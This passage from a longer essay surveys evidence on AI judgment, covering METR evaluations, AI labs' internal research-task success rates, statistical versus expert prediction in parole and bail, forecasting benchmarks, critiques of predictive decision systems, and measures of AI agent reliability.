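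The two statements are compatible if they refer to different sets of designs, or if a design can meet METR's minimum standard without anyone at METR wanting to use it. The latter is common enough in other fields, where a competent grant proposal may not be worth funding. Either way, the models have progressed within a year to somewhere around the minimum. It would be wrong to cite only the zero, which makes the models look hopeless, or only the "borderline above", which makes them look ready.

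In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had also used a dataset of rated conceptual arguments in September, as one of five tests of Opus 5.5 before its release. When a test compares a model's judgments with people's ratings, the model loses marks for disagreeing with the raters even where the raters are wrong. The models' worse performance is therefore good evidence that they don't yet judge arguments as people do, but somewhat weaker evidence that they judge them badly.

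Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often warned against reading too much into benchmarks, welcomed METR's move towards more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Each data point takes expert time, and the experts may disagree, so progress in judgment may never be charted as clearly as progress in software.

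### What AI companies report about their own research

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how well agents do the tasks that the companies' own researchers give them. These tasks are messier than benchmark tasks and closer to a real grant of authority, since someone wanted the result. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) has the most detailed data. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents working on their own had an estimated success rate of 23% in March and 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

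Agents' success rates varied widely by type of work. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce a new model, but only 35% at launching those runs and 25% at writing code for the software that serves finished models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for broader categories from August to October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. It also reports that agents needed close supervision because work that looked finished could contain mistakes that took people a long time to correct.

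If the two bands stand for tasks of three and six hours, METR's formula puts the 50% horizon at roughly 54 minutes in March and 2 hours 20 minutes in October, while the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 17. A fit to two points is crude, and both 80% figures lie far outside the bands, but the pattern is plausible. Agents improved a lot at tasks they used to fail almost every time, but the length of task they could reliably complete grew much less.

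Naam makes a similar argument with more data. He puts the 80% horizon for real tasks at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. He sets the OpenAI figure higher than the company's data give directly, to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. He calculates that the horizon predicted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score that combines many benchmarks, is 33 times as long as his estimate for OpenAI and 41 times as long as his estimate for Google. He adds that the real 80% horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies.

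Part of that gap comes from how the two sources time people. METR uses the times of a generally skilled programmer, and Naam acknowledges that an expert in the particular field might be as much as ten times faster. OpenAI's times refer to its own researchers' work, so the same job could count as two hours in METR's suite and twelve minutes at OpenAI. Naam's multiples also compare real data with an extrapolation. He gives 4 hours for Mythos Preview on METR's own tasks, which is 15 times as long as 16 minutes, and a tenfold difference in timing would account for most of that gap. The true gap is probably wider, because OpenAI's October models are newer than Mythos Preview. Still, it is hard to say how much of it is due to messy work and how much to the difference in timing.

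A separate difficulty with the growth rate is that researchers tend to give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, so a flat success rate could hide real progress. OpenAI warned about this, according to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The article also reports that OpenAI's staff consider the agents worse than themselves at choosing promising research directions and at assessing the quality of code, data and scientific writing. Most of the central ideas behind the company's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra models came from people. Researchers working on safety and on the later stages of training credited people with all the central ideas. Some who worked on the first stage said they had developed ideas together with an agent, and one said an agent had suggested important ones.

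These researchers have an interest in the answer, since few would like to report that a program has better ideas than they do. But they know both their own ideas and the agents' first-hand, and they were generous about the agents in other respects. When asked what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, they gave median answers of 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. One researcher, who works on the first stage of training, thought their own judgment of which ideas deserved attention was still better than the agents', but was not at all sure that this would last.

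Anthropic let METR examine its internal data between August and October 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks nearly twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement.

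Even if METR's estimate is correct, it is weak evidence about AI systems' judgment. The index behind it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and METR noted that it may therefore exaggerate the real improvement. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI contributes to research there mainly by assisting people, and less by working fully autonomously. A laboratory can double its speed this way while people still choose what to work on.

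### Open-ended research with a clear score

Some research is open-ended in its methods even though anyone can check the result. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in as little time as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, in 82 recorded steps. Entrants may change almost anything about the training method, and they can tell whether a change helped by timing the run.

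METR used the contest to compare what people and machines achieve for the same money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR interviewed two leading contributors and estimated that a 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Most of that time goes on ideas that fail. Six models started from a highly optimised record and could spend up to $10,000 per run. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%.

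METR's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which a person and a machine would achieve equal gains. Estimates for the models ranged from $0 to $3,300, so the best model was estimated to outperform a human contributor only on budgets below $3,300. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the models' ideas could go into the project, but found many of them unoriginal, and singled out one low-level optimisation by GPT-5.5 for praise. The human cost is very uncertain, and stronger models have appeared since.

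If models do poorly on judgment tasks only because those tasks lack a clear score, they should have done very well on the speedrun, which has a very clear score. They did only moderately well, which suggests that they also had trouble coming up with good ideas. But the record they started from already included 78 rounds of human improvements, and a newcomer to the contest might have done no better.

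A stricter test would also remove the clear score. Researchers could give agents the question behind an unpublished paper and ask its authors to judge the answer. Establishing a success rate would take many papers, and authors who have already answered a question may judge someone else's answer harshly.

### Choosing a research direction

The rapid growth in the checkable work that systems can complete is consistent with their weaker results on judgment, and neither should be used to forecast the other. Suppose the time horizon keeps doubling. Two years of one person's work is about 3,600 hours, a little under eight doublings from 16 hours. A system would reach this in about two years at METR's fastest rate and in just over four at its slowest. It would then complete half of all well-defined two-year projects, if anyone could build a test from them. The head of a laboratory would still have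 to choose which project was worth two years, and a system's success at carrying out projects would be only indirect evidence of how well it could choose them.

Today the direct evidence favours leaving that choice with people. Models have only recently reached about the minimum standard at designing evaluations, which is a small research direction in itself. Their ideas in the speedrun were usable but often unoriginal, and the people who work with the strongest agents every day think their own judgment is better. None of this is conclusive, and nearly all of it comes from research on AI, where the companies have the most data. There is also hardly any systematic evidence that heads of laboratories choose well. But a laboratory that handed the choice to models now would be relying on an ability that models have not yet shown in any test.

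The growth in checkable work that agents can do can still change how a group chooses a direction. TechRadar reports that agents have reduced some work on experimental tools at OpenAI from several days to one. If a group can try a direction in two weeks instead of three months, its head can start five small projects and drop four, instead of the group arguing about which one to attempt. Agents can do much of the work on each trial, and people can check the result. The original choice then matters less, because a mistake wastes two weeks instead of three months.

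Using quick trials to choose research directions works only for directions that produce early results. After two weeks, an idea whose value will take three years to appear looks the same as one with no value, so a laboratory that decides everything by quick trials will tend to drop such ideas. Someone has to protect a few of them based on argument alone, and judging such arguments is one of the tasks on which the models did worse than people.

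## Predicting what people and events will do

Many decisions depend on a forecast. The head of a laboratory who protects an idea that is slow to produce results is betting on how it will turn out, a court forecasts whether a defendant will return, and a lender forecasts whether a borrower will repay. Better reasoning can't make up for missing information, just as it can't help someone predict the toss of a fair coin. If 100 defendants have identical records and 30 of them miss court, someone who has only the records can do no better than give each defendant a 30% chance of doing so.

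A machine can predict better than every expert and still be wrong too often to be trusted with a decision. Whether it predicts well enough depends on how often it is wrong, how much harm its mistakes cause, and what else could be done.

### Statistical rules against experts

In *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Recht (2025) traces the evidence back to parole decisions in Illinois in the 1920s. The sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 factors, including age, type of offence and work history, and scored each prisoner by counting the factors in his favour. He compared these scores with the forecasts of two prison psychiatrists, using the records of 1,000 men.

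| Forecaster | Correct when predicting success on parole | Correct when predicting a violation |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's points | 86% | 51% |

The points did at least as well as either psychiatrist in both columns, and they produced a forecast for every man, whereas the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain". But about half of the men whom the points marked as likely violators did not violate parole, so a board that kept all the marked men in prison would have held those men unnecessarily.

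The psychologist Paul Meehl discussed this study and about a dozen others in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He found that formulas were seldom worse than experts, and often better, when both received the same information and the outcome had to be one of a few possibilities. He still considered clinicians indispensable for open-ended questions, and they might have to observe the patient first to collect the data a formula needed.

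William Grove and colleagues published a larger comparison in 2000, covering 136 studies in medicine and psychology. Formulas were substantially more accurate in 46% of the studies, experts were in 6%, and the two were about equal in the other 48%. "Substantially" meant a gap of roughly nine or ten percentage points, not the five that Recht gives. A 2006 review by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues covered 48 predictions; 52% favoured statistical methods and 10% favoured clinicians. A formula is therefore a safe choice for matching an expert cheaply, but it was no real improvement in close to half of the comparisons.

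Recht argues that this result follows almost automatically from the way researchers keep score. Take a group of people with the same recorded facts, and let q be the share of them for whom the event happens. A forecaster gives everyone in the group a probability p. The Brier score, a common measure, is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so lower is better. The group's average score is

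q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

This score is lowest when p = q, where it equals q(1 − q). For the 100 defendants, a forecast of 30% scores 0.21, while 20% scores 0.22 and 50% scores 0.25. A judge who varies the forecast within the group on a hunch will usually do worse, unless the hunch draws on information outside the record. The best forecast is a frequency, which a statistical method finds by counting.

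For this reason, Recht calls the contest a rigged game. That seems slightly unfair to Meehl, because experts could have learned roughly the right frequencies from long practice, and researchers needed the studies to find out that experts often had not.

Experts usually reply that they notice things the formula misses. Meehl's example was a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will ignore the 90% figure. Meehl accepted that clinicians might spot such exceptions, but wanted someone to count how often they were right when they claimed to have found one. A clinician who claims an exception for every tenth patient may do more harm by overriding the formula than the formula does by missing the real exceptions.

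### The New York bail study

Pre-trial release has few possible outcomes and many past cases, which seem to suit it to a formula. But courts never learn how the defendants they jailed would have behaved, which researchers call the selective-labels problem. Suppose that judges release people with long criminal records only when a relative comes to court to vouch for them, and that the files do not record this. An algorithm trained on released defendants will rate long records as fairly harmless and recommend releasing people for whom nobody has vouched.

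Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) addressed this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, using about 758,000 cases from New York City. They trained an algorithm on the defendant's age, current charge and prior record, mainly to predict failure to appear in court, the only risk judges were supposed to consider under New York law. The paper's headline figures for "crime" refer to failure to appear.

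The researchers' method relies on differences between judges. Some release many more defendants than others, and the courts assigned cases almost at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar people. Suppose that lenient judges release 900 of every 1,000 defendants and strict judges release 800. The researchers start with the 900, whose behaviour is known, and use the algorithm to pick the 100 with the highest predicted risk. They treat these 100 as jailed, which leaves 800 people free, as many as the strict judges released. If 100 of the algorithm's 800 missed court and 120 of the strict judges' 800 did, the algorithm was better at choosing whom to jail.

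This comparison does not require anyone to guess how jailed defendants would have behaved, but the algorithm can only add people to those a lenient judge has already jailed. The comparison therefore tests a lenient judge followed by an algorithm, and provides little evidence about an algorithm working alone.

In Kleinberg and colleagues' policy simulation, the algorithm did better than the judges. It could cut "crime" by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and these gains were possible while reducing racial disparities.

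The simulation needs stronger assumptions than the comparison of judges, because the algorithm would release some people whom judges had jailed. The researchers estimated how these people would have behaved from the outcomes of released defendants with similar files, then checked how the results changed if the jailed defendants were riskier than the released ones. The evidence that the algorithm can identify dangerous releases is therefore stronger than the evidence that it could safely reduce the number of people in jail by 42%.

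The study is strong evidence that a machine can rank defendants by risk better than judges do. Judges released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest, and about 56% of those released then missed court. The other 44% came back. A better ranking is enough to improve a court's decisions if the court has a fixed number of jail places to fill, but it doesn't settle whether a 56% risk of missing a hearing justifies jailing someone who has not been convicted.

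### The Fragile Families Challenge

Even the best available method predicts some outcomes badly. For *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) organised a contest to measure how accurately such outcomes could be predicted. They used a study that had followed thousands of American families since the birth of a child around 2000. Interviewers had questioned parents, teachers and children, and had visited homes to run tests. The contest data covered 4,242 families, with 12,942 variables for each.

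Teams had to predict six outcomes when the child was 15:

- the child's school grades
- the child's grit, or perseverance
- whether the family had been evicted
- the household's material hardship
- whether the main carer had been laid off
- whether the main carer had taken part in job training

Contestants received the answers for half of the families and predicted them for the rest. The organisers kept some of the remaining answers secret until the contest ended, so nobody could tune a model to fit them. Of the teams that entered, 160 submitted valid entries, and many of these used machine learning.

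The measure of success was R², which is 1 minus the forecast's total squared error divided by the total squared error from guessing the average for everyone. A perfect forecast scores 1, and one no better than guessing the average scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for material hardship and grades, and about 0.05 for each of the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means the typical error is about 11% smaller than from guessing the average, and an R² of 0.05 means it is only 2.5% smaller.

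Salganik and colleagues also tried a simple model with four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, her education and her marital status, all at the birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome, or something close to it, from when the child was nine. This model was only slightly worse than the best entry for each outcome, and it beat many of the other entries.

The errors suggest that the data limited the forecasts more than the methods did. Teams used very different techniques, yet their forecasts were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. Nearly all of them were wrong about the same families, mostly those with unusual results, such as a child with very high grades or a household that had been evicted. Combining the forecasts hardly improved accuracy.

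Ian Lundberg and colleagues, including some of the organisers, later interviewed 40 of the families to find out why. Their paper, *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), divides the error in a forecast into two parts. Irreducible error remains even if the forecaster knows the exact frequency of the outcome, like the 0.21 for the 100 defendants, for every combination of recorded facts. It comes from unmeasured facts and from events after the last interview. Learning error arises because the forecaster has to estimate those frequencies from a limited number of families.

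Recording more facts about each family may reduce the irreducible error, but it can increase the learning error, because fewer families then share any given combination of facts and the frequencies are harder to learn. With 12,942 variables, probably no two families were alike. Data on a million families would reduce the learning error, and some outcomes might then be more predictable than they were in the contest. But no amount of data collected when a child is nine would reveal an illness that strikes the family when the child is 12.

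The contest did not include forecasts by teachers or social workers, so it provides no evidence on whether machines predict these outcomes better than people. Machines may well do better, since people face the same irreducible error and often add their own. The contest does show that the machines' predictions were far too inaccurate to single out families for eviction help, let alone for an investigation. Salganik and colleagues limit their conclusion to six outcomes in one study, and advise governments to check, before paying for a complex model, whether it predicts better than a simple one or an expert.

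### When experience leads to good forecasts

Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in expert judgment, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters and nurses whose intuitions were often excellent. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the two psychologists agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough for some signs to predict what follows, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those signs through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Chess meets both conditions, while long-range political forecasting meets neither. A forecaster's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold.

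No method, human or machine, can learn from a world without regularities. But a statistical model can use regularities too faint for a person to notice, and it applies them the same way every time. Kahneman and Klein gave this as one reason formulas do relatively well where prediction is hard.

The regularities also have to hold in the place where the machine is used. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that the company Epic sold to hundreds of American hospitals to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Epic claimed an AUC of between 0.76 and 0.83, but outside researchers measured 0.63. The AUC is the chance that the tool gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so a coin toss would achieve 0.5. In another example, courts used a risk tool in places where violent reoffending was less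 than a tenth as common as in the tool's training data, and the tool's thresholds led courts to jail people unnecessarily.

Machines depend less than people on prompt feedback. A doctor who learns the result five years later has probably forgotten the patient, but a model can still learn from five-year-old files. Slow feedback still does harm when conditions change in the meantime. Recht notes that technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems, while some medical risk scores remain unchanged for decades even though they become ineffective within years. Missing feedback is worse because waiting longer will not supply it. For machines, a useful version of the second condition would require recent feedback that also covers the cases earlier decisions excluded.

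Eye referrals come fairly close to meeting both conditions, because disease looks much the same from year to year and a specialist can check a sample of the patients the machine did not refer. Courts have many past cases but only one-sided feedback. Choosing a research direction provides hardly any feedback, so there is little reason to trust a machine's intuition or a professor's without further evidence.

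### Forecasting world events

Statistical formulas need many similar past cases, which don't exist for a question such as whether a particular ceasefire will last until June. Language models can attempt such questions because they can read the news and reason about it. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, tests them on events that haven't happened yet, so the answers cannot be in a model's training data. It compares the models with members of the public and superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests.

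In October 2025, the institute reported a Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, after adjusting for the difficulty of the questions. These are roughly the scores a forecaster would get by always giving the correct answer a 72% chance and a 68% chance, respectively. Language models had already overtaken the public. If the trend continued linearly, they would match superforecasters in about November 2026, with a plausible range from December 2025 to January 2028. Much stronger models than GPT-4.5 have appeared since, so the 2025 gap is a poor guide to whether superforecasters are still ahead.

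The forecasting site Metaculus compares automated forecasters with a team of professionals. The professionals beat the best bots in each of the first four quarterly rounds, from mid-2024 to mid-2025. In the site's open contest in summer 2025, a system from the British start-up Mantic finished eighth among more than 500 entrants. Machines could thus already forecast better than most people who enter such contests, but not as well as the best.

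These scores can overstate forecasting skill, because a model that sees the price on a prediction market can score well by repeating it. Contest questions also have clear answers that usually arrive within months, and few organisations make decisions that can be checked so clearly or so soon. More importantly, a decision-maker wants to know what would happen under each option. If a minister asks whether sanctions would end a war and then imposes them, nobody can score the forecast of what would have happened without them. This is the selective-labels problem again, and here there is no large set of similar wars, handled by more lenient ministers, to use for comparison.

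### The case against deciding by prediction

Wang and colleagues argue that some decisions based on forecasts are illegitimate unless the developer can show otherwise. They use the term "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then make a decision about that person based on the prediction. The term does not cover software that applies a written welfare rule or imitates how human examiners marked in the past. They reviewed 387 documents, found 47 examples and studied eight, including the pre-trial tool COMPAS. They found at least partial evidence of the same seven flaws in all eight.

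Some of these flaws would remain even if every forecast were accurate. ImpactPro selected patients for extra care by predicting what their care would cost, as a stand-in for how ill they were. Care for people who struggle to get treatment costs less than their needs would suggest, so the tool could predict costs accurately and still select the wrong patients. A decision can also change the outcome being predicted. For example, if a court sets high bail because it expects a defendant to reoffend, the bail can make reoffending more likely.

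Other flaws concern accuracy, including poor data, the limits of prediction and unequal performance between groups. Two further flaws arise once people respond to the system. First, people who are wrongly scored need a way to challenge the score, and providing one reduces the savings that made automation attractive. A Dutch system wrongly accused some 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, often because of incorrect data they could not correct, and the government eventually resigned over it. Second, people can change their behaviour to get a better score. A proposal to allocate kidneys by how long each patient was expected to live after a transplant would have given people with failing kidneys a reason to neglect them, since patients whose kidneys failed younger would have had a better chance of a transplant.

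Researchers disagree most sharply over how often a forecast is all that a decision needs. In *Prediction Policy Problems* (2015), Kleinberg and three co-authors argued that many policy problems are like deciding whether to carry an umbrella, where a good forecast is enough because the umbrella has no effect on the rain. Wang and colleagues replied that they have not come across a real problem where one could find the best intervention without knowing what causes what.

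Bail depends on prediction alone more than most decisions do, because a defendant in jail can't miss a hearing by staying at home. But a court has more options than jail and release. Alissa Fishbane, Aurelie Ouss and Anuj Shah found in 2020 that clearer summons forms and text-message reminders reduced missed hearings for minor offences in New York by 13% to 21%. A risk score predicts who is likely to miss court but not who would come if reminded, so a court that looks only at the score may jail someone who would have come after a text message.

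The most obvious reply to Wang and colleagues is that people have many of the same flaws. Mullainathan, one of the economists behind the bail study, describes a justice system that is inconsistent, makes predictable mistakes and affects groups unequally. Judges also make predictions, usually without learning what the people they jailed would have done, and few defendants can find out exactly why a judge distrusted them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that human judgment is noisy, costly and biased. If only machine decisions have to be justified as legitimate, a worse human practice may continue simply because it was already in place.

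This reply is strong, but it mostly defends the claim that machines predict better than people, while most of the objections are to the claim that they predict well enough to decide. If a judge and a program both rely on a forecast that is wrong half the time, the program's small advantage is a reason to prefer it to the judge, but also a reason to ask whether anyone should base that decision on a forecast. A state could instead use a simple rule that people can understand and plan around. Wang and colleagues imagine a state that replaces its minimum driving age with a test of each teenager's predicted accident risk. Families can no longer plan for when a child will drive, and some move to wealthier districts to improve their child's score.

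It makes sense to put the burden of proof on whoever introduces a system, since they chose it and hold the data. But presuming that every such system is illegitimate is too blunt, because the flaws are much less serious in deciding whether to offer a struggling student extra tutoring than in deciding whether to jail a defendant. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) suggests a more gradual approach, with questions for developers to answer before they build anything, about whether the prediction task is legitimate and whether the data suit it. ImpactPro might well have failed at that stage, since its developers would have had to defend using cost as a measure of need.

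The best test for a system that passes is to compare what happens with and without it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) argues for treating a deployed predictive system as an intervention, like a new drug. A city could randomly assign some courts to use a risk score and others to send reminders, then count missed hearings, new offences, days in jail and lost jobs. This would measure the effects of the decision as well as the accuracy of the forecast. Such a trial is feasible for bail, where thousands of cases finish within a year or two, but hardly possible for choosing a research direction.

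## Reliability when the same decision is made many times

A city that compares courts with and without a risk score learns how well the score performs on average. But an organisation that lets a machine make decisions also has to deal with the consequences of each one, and there are often thousands. The average doesn't show which cases the machine will get wrong, whether it would get the same case wrong again tomorrow, or how bad its worst mistake will be.

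### What an average success rate leaves out

Suppose that two refund systems both make the right decision 80% of the time. The first is always right on the same 80% of requests and always wrong on the rest. The second has an 80% chance of being right each time it decides any request. Running each system once on each request would not reveal this difference, because both would score about 80%.

Repeated runs can distinguish two systems that have the same average accuracy. Suppose one system always gets the same 80% of requests right and always fails on the rest, while another has an independent 80% chance of success on every attempt. If a tester picks a request at random and runs each system on it eight times, the first has an 80% chance of being right all eight times, and the second has a chance of 0.8⁸, or about 17%. If one success in eight is enough, the first still scores 80%, but the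 second scores almost 100%. Researchers call the strict measure, where all k attempts must succeed, pass^k, and the lenient one, where at least one must succeed, pass@k. A supplier that quotes only pass@k can make an erratic system look nearly perfect.

An erratic system treats customers with identical claims differently, and it rewards people who keep trying. If it refuses a bad claim 80% of the time, someone who submits the claim five times has a 67% chance of being paid. When a system is consistent, a firm can send people the kinds of cases it is known to get wrong. But a fraudster who finds one of its faults before the firm does can exploit it every day until somebody notices.

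The erratic system is also easier to repair. If the firm runs it five times on each request and takes the majority decision, accuracy rises from 80% to 94%, and with fifteen runs it reaches 99.6%. Voting doesn't help the first system, which makes the same mistakes on every run. Voting also requires that errors be independent and that the software can repeat the decision before anything takes effect. A program can decide on a refund five times before paying it, but voting wouldn't work for an agent that sends an email on each run, because the emails can't be taken back.

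Most real systems fall between these two. Outcome consistency measures where they fall by averaging (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed on a given task. The first system scores 1, the second scores 0.36, and a system that succeeds half the time on every task scores 0. The score does not depend on whether the outcome is correct, so a system that always fails also scores 1.

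### Measuring reliability in AI agents

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve measures for AI agents, including outcome consistency. The Princeton University researchers looked at how aviation, nuclear power, carmaking and other dangerous industries judge their equipment, and found four recurring concerns.

| Dimension | What it covers | Main measures |
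|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Repeated runs under the same conditions | Same outcome, similar actions in a similar order, similar cost |
| Robustness | Changed conditions | Accuracy after tool faults, format changes or rewording, as a share of normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence is informative | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
| Safety | Breaches of set rules | How often breaches occur and how severe they are |

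Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse. An agent that claims 80% confidence in every answer and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong. Discrimination is the chance that an agent reports higher confidence on a randomly chosen success than on a randomly chosen failure, which is the same statistic as the sepsis tool's AUC. It matters most to a firm that wants the agent to hand doubtful cases to a person.

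Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, working with files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, an agent deals with a simulated airline customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the team used the remaining 26.

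Each agent attempted every task five times. The team also reworded each instruction in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as date formats. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100. Another language model, GPT-4o, read the records to find rule violations, such as refunding more than the customer had paid.

The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It excludes safety because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1% would still have a good average. The values below come from the Princeton team's online dashboard, on the pages *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and, for the Gemini models, *Provider*.

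| Model and tasks | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.5, τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, GAIA | 52.5% | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GAIA | 76.2% | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.82 |

Between the two Gemini models, the error rate on GAIA fell by half, from 47.5% to 23.8%, while overall reliability rose only from 0.78 to 0.82. This is typical of the study, in which reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where agents can take a much wider range of actions. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced.

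The dimensions of reliability didn't improve together. Most agents handled failing tools and changed formats well but had more trouble with rewording. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept only 69% of its normal GAIA accuracy when the questions were reworded. Its successor, Gemini 3.5 Flash, kept 88% and was better calibrated, meaning its confidence was closer to its actual accuracy. But its discrimination, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, fell from 0.77 to 0.57. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because a large model has more ways of solving a problem and doesn't always choose the same one.

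An outcome consistency of 0.83 may sound better than it is. With five runs, a task on which one run differs from the other four scores 0.36. An agent would get GPT-5.5's 0.83 on τ-bench if all five runs agreed on 19 of the 26 tasks and one run differed on each of the other seven. Five runs also tend to overstate an erratic agent's consistency, because its runs sometimes all agree by luck. The expected score is (2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/5, so the second refund system would score about 0.49 on average instead of 0.36.

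Predictability is not entirely independent of accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures that way. They score predictability as 1 minus the Brier score of the agent's stated confidence, which equals accuracy for an agent that always claims to be certain. Gemini 2.5 Flash is close to this case on τ-bench, with an accuracy of 59% and a predictability of 0.60. Some of the measured gain in reliability is therefore a gain in accuracy counted again. This strengthens the main finding, because the separate improvement in reliability must be even smaller than it looks.

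The study has other limits, most of which its authors list. Its two sets of tasks cover little of what agents do, and a single τ-bench task accounts for almost four percentage points of the score. The researchers tested each set with only one arrangement of tools and instructions, and better software around the model might make it steadier. They also turned off deliberate randomness where possible, so an agent in ordinary use may vary more. The results predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which may not have the same weaknesses to the same degree.

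A system that is always right is also consistent, so a common objection is that reliability will follow as models improve. Rabanser and colleagues accept the premise but reply that no current agent is near perfect accuracy on realistic tasks. Their reply is convincing for now, though it depends on how hard the task is. In *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*, Toloka, a company that sells data for training and testing AI, reports that the best of 18 models, GPT-5.5, solved 52% of routine business tasks in all five runs, and about 60% under the most generous scoring. If the generous score counts a single success in five runs, the model failed about 40% of the tasks every time and had mixed results on only about 8%, so better ability would help far more than better consistency for that work.

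The reliability an organisation needs also depends on how much authority it gives the machine. A programmer who reads every suggestion can use an assistant that is wrong one time in ten. The same assistant would be unacceptable if its changes took effect unread, unless the organisation could predict which ones would be wrong.

### When small errors add up

Small errors compound in long tasks such as the Tower of Hanoi. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake has about an even chance (0.99⁷⁰) of completing 70 steps. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has used similar reasoning to argue that models writing one token at a time must go wrong in long answers.

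The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that every error is fatal and that errors are independent. Neither is generally true of agents. Suppose a model writes 100,000 tokens during a task and succeeds half the time. If every wrong token were fatal, its error rate would have to be only about seven in a million. More likely, the model makes many more errors than this, and most of them are harmless or get corrected.

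Checking each step makes an agent much more likely to finish a long task. If a test after each step catches 90% of mistakes and the agent redoes the steps that fail, the error rate per step drops from 1% to about 0.1%, and the chance of completing 70 steps rises from 49% to 93%. Programming suits agents partly because faulty code often fails visibly, so the agent can try again.

If the test catches only 20% of mistakes, the chance of completing the task is 57%. A catch rate this low can easily occur when a second copy of the same model does the checking, because it tends to overlook what the first copy overlooked. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together. An engineer who finds that each of two agents misses 1% of errors therefore can't multiply the two rates and conclude that only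 one error in 10,000 will get past both. A different model may do better, and a simple program that compares the refund with the price paid will do better still at catching that particular error.

Dependence between steps can also make failure more likely than the simple formula predicts. An agent that writes a wrong order number into its notes may rely on it for the rest of the task, so later steps are much more likely to fail than the first. If an agent drafts, calculates and looks things up for 67 steps and then takes three that it can't undo, a thorough check just before those three can remove most of the accumulated risk, so it makes sense to concentrate checking there instead of spreading it evenly.

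### Showing that failures are rare

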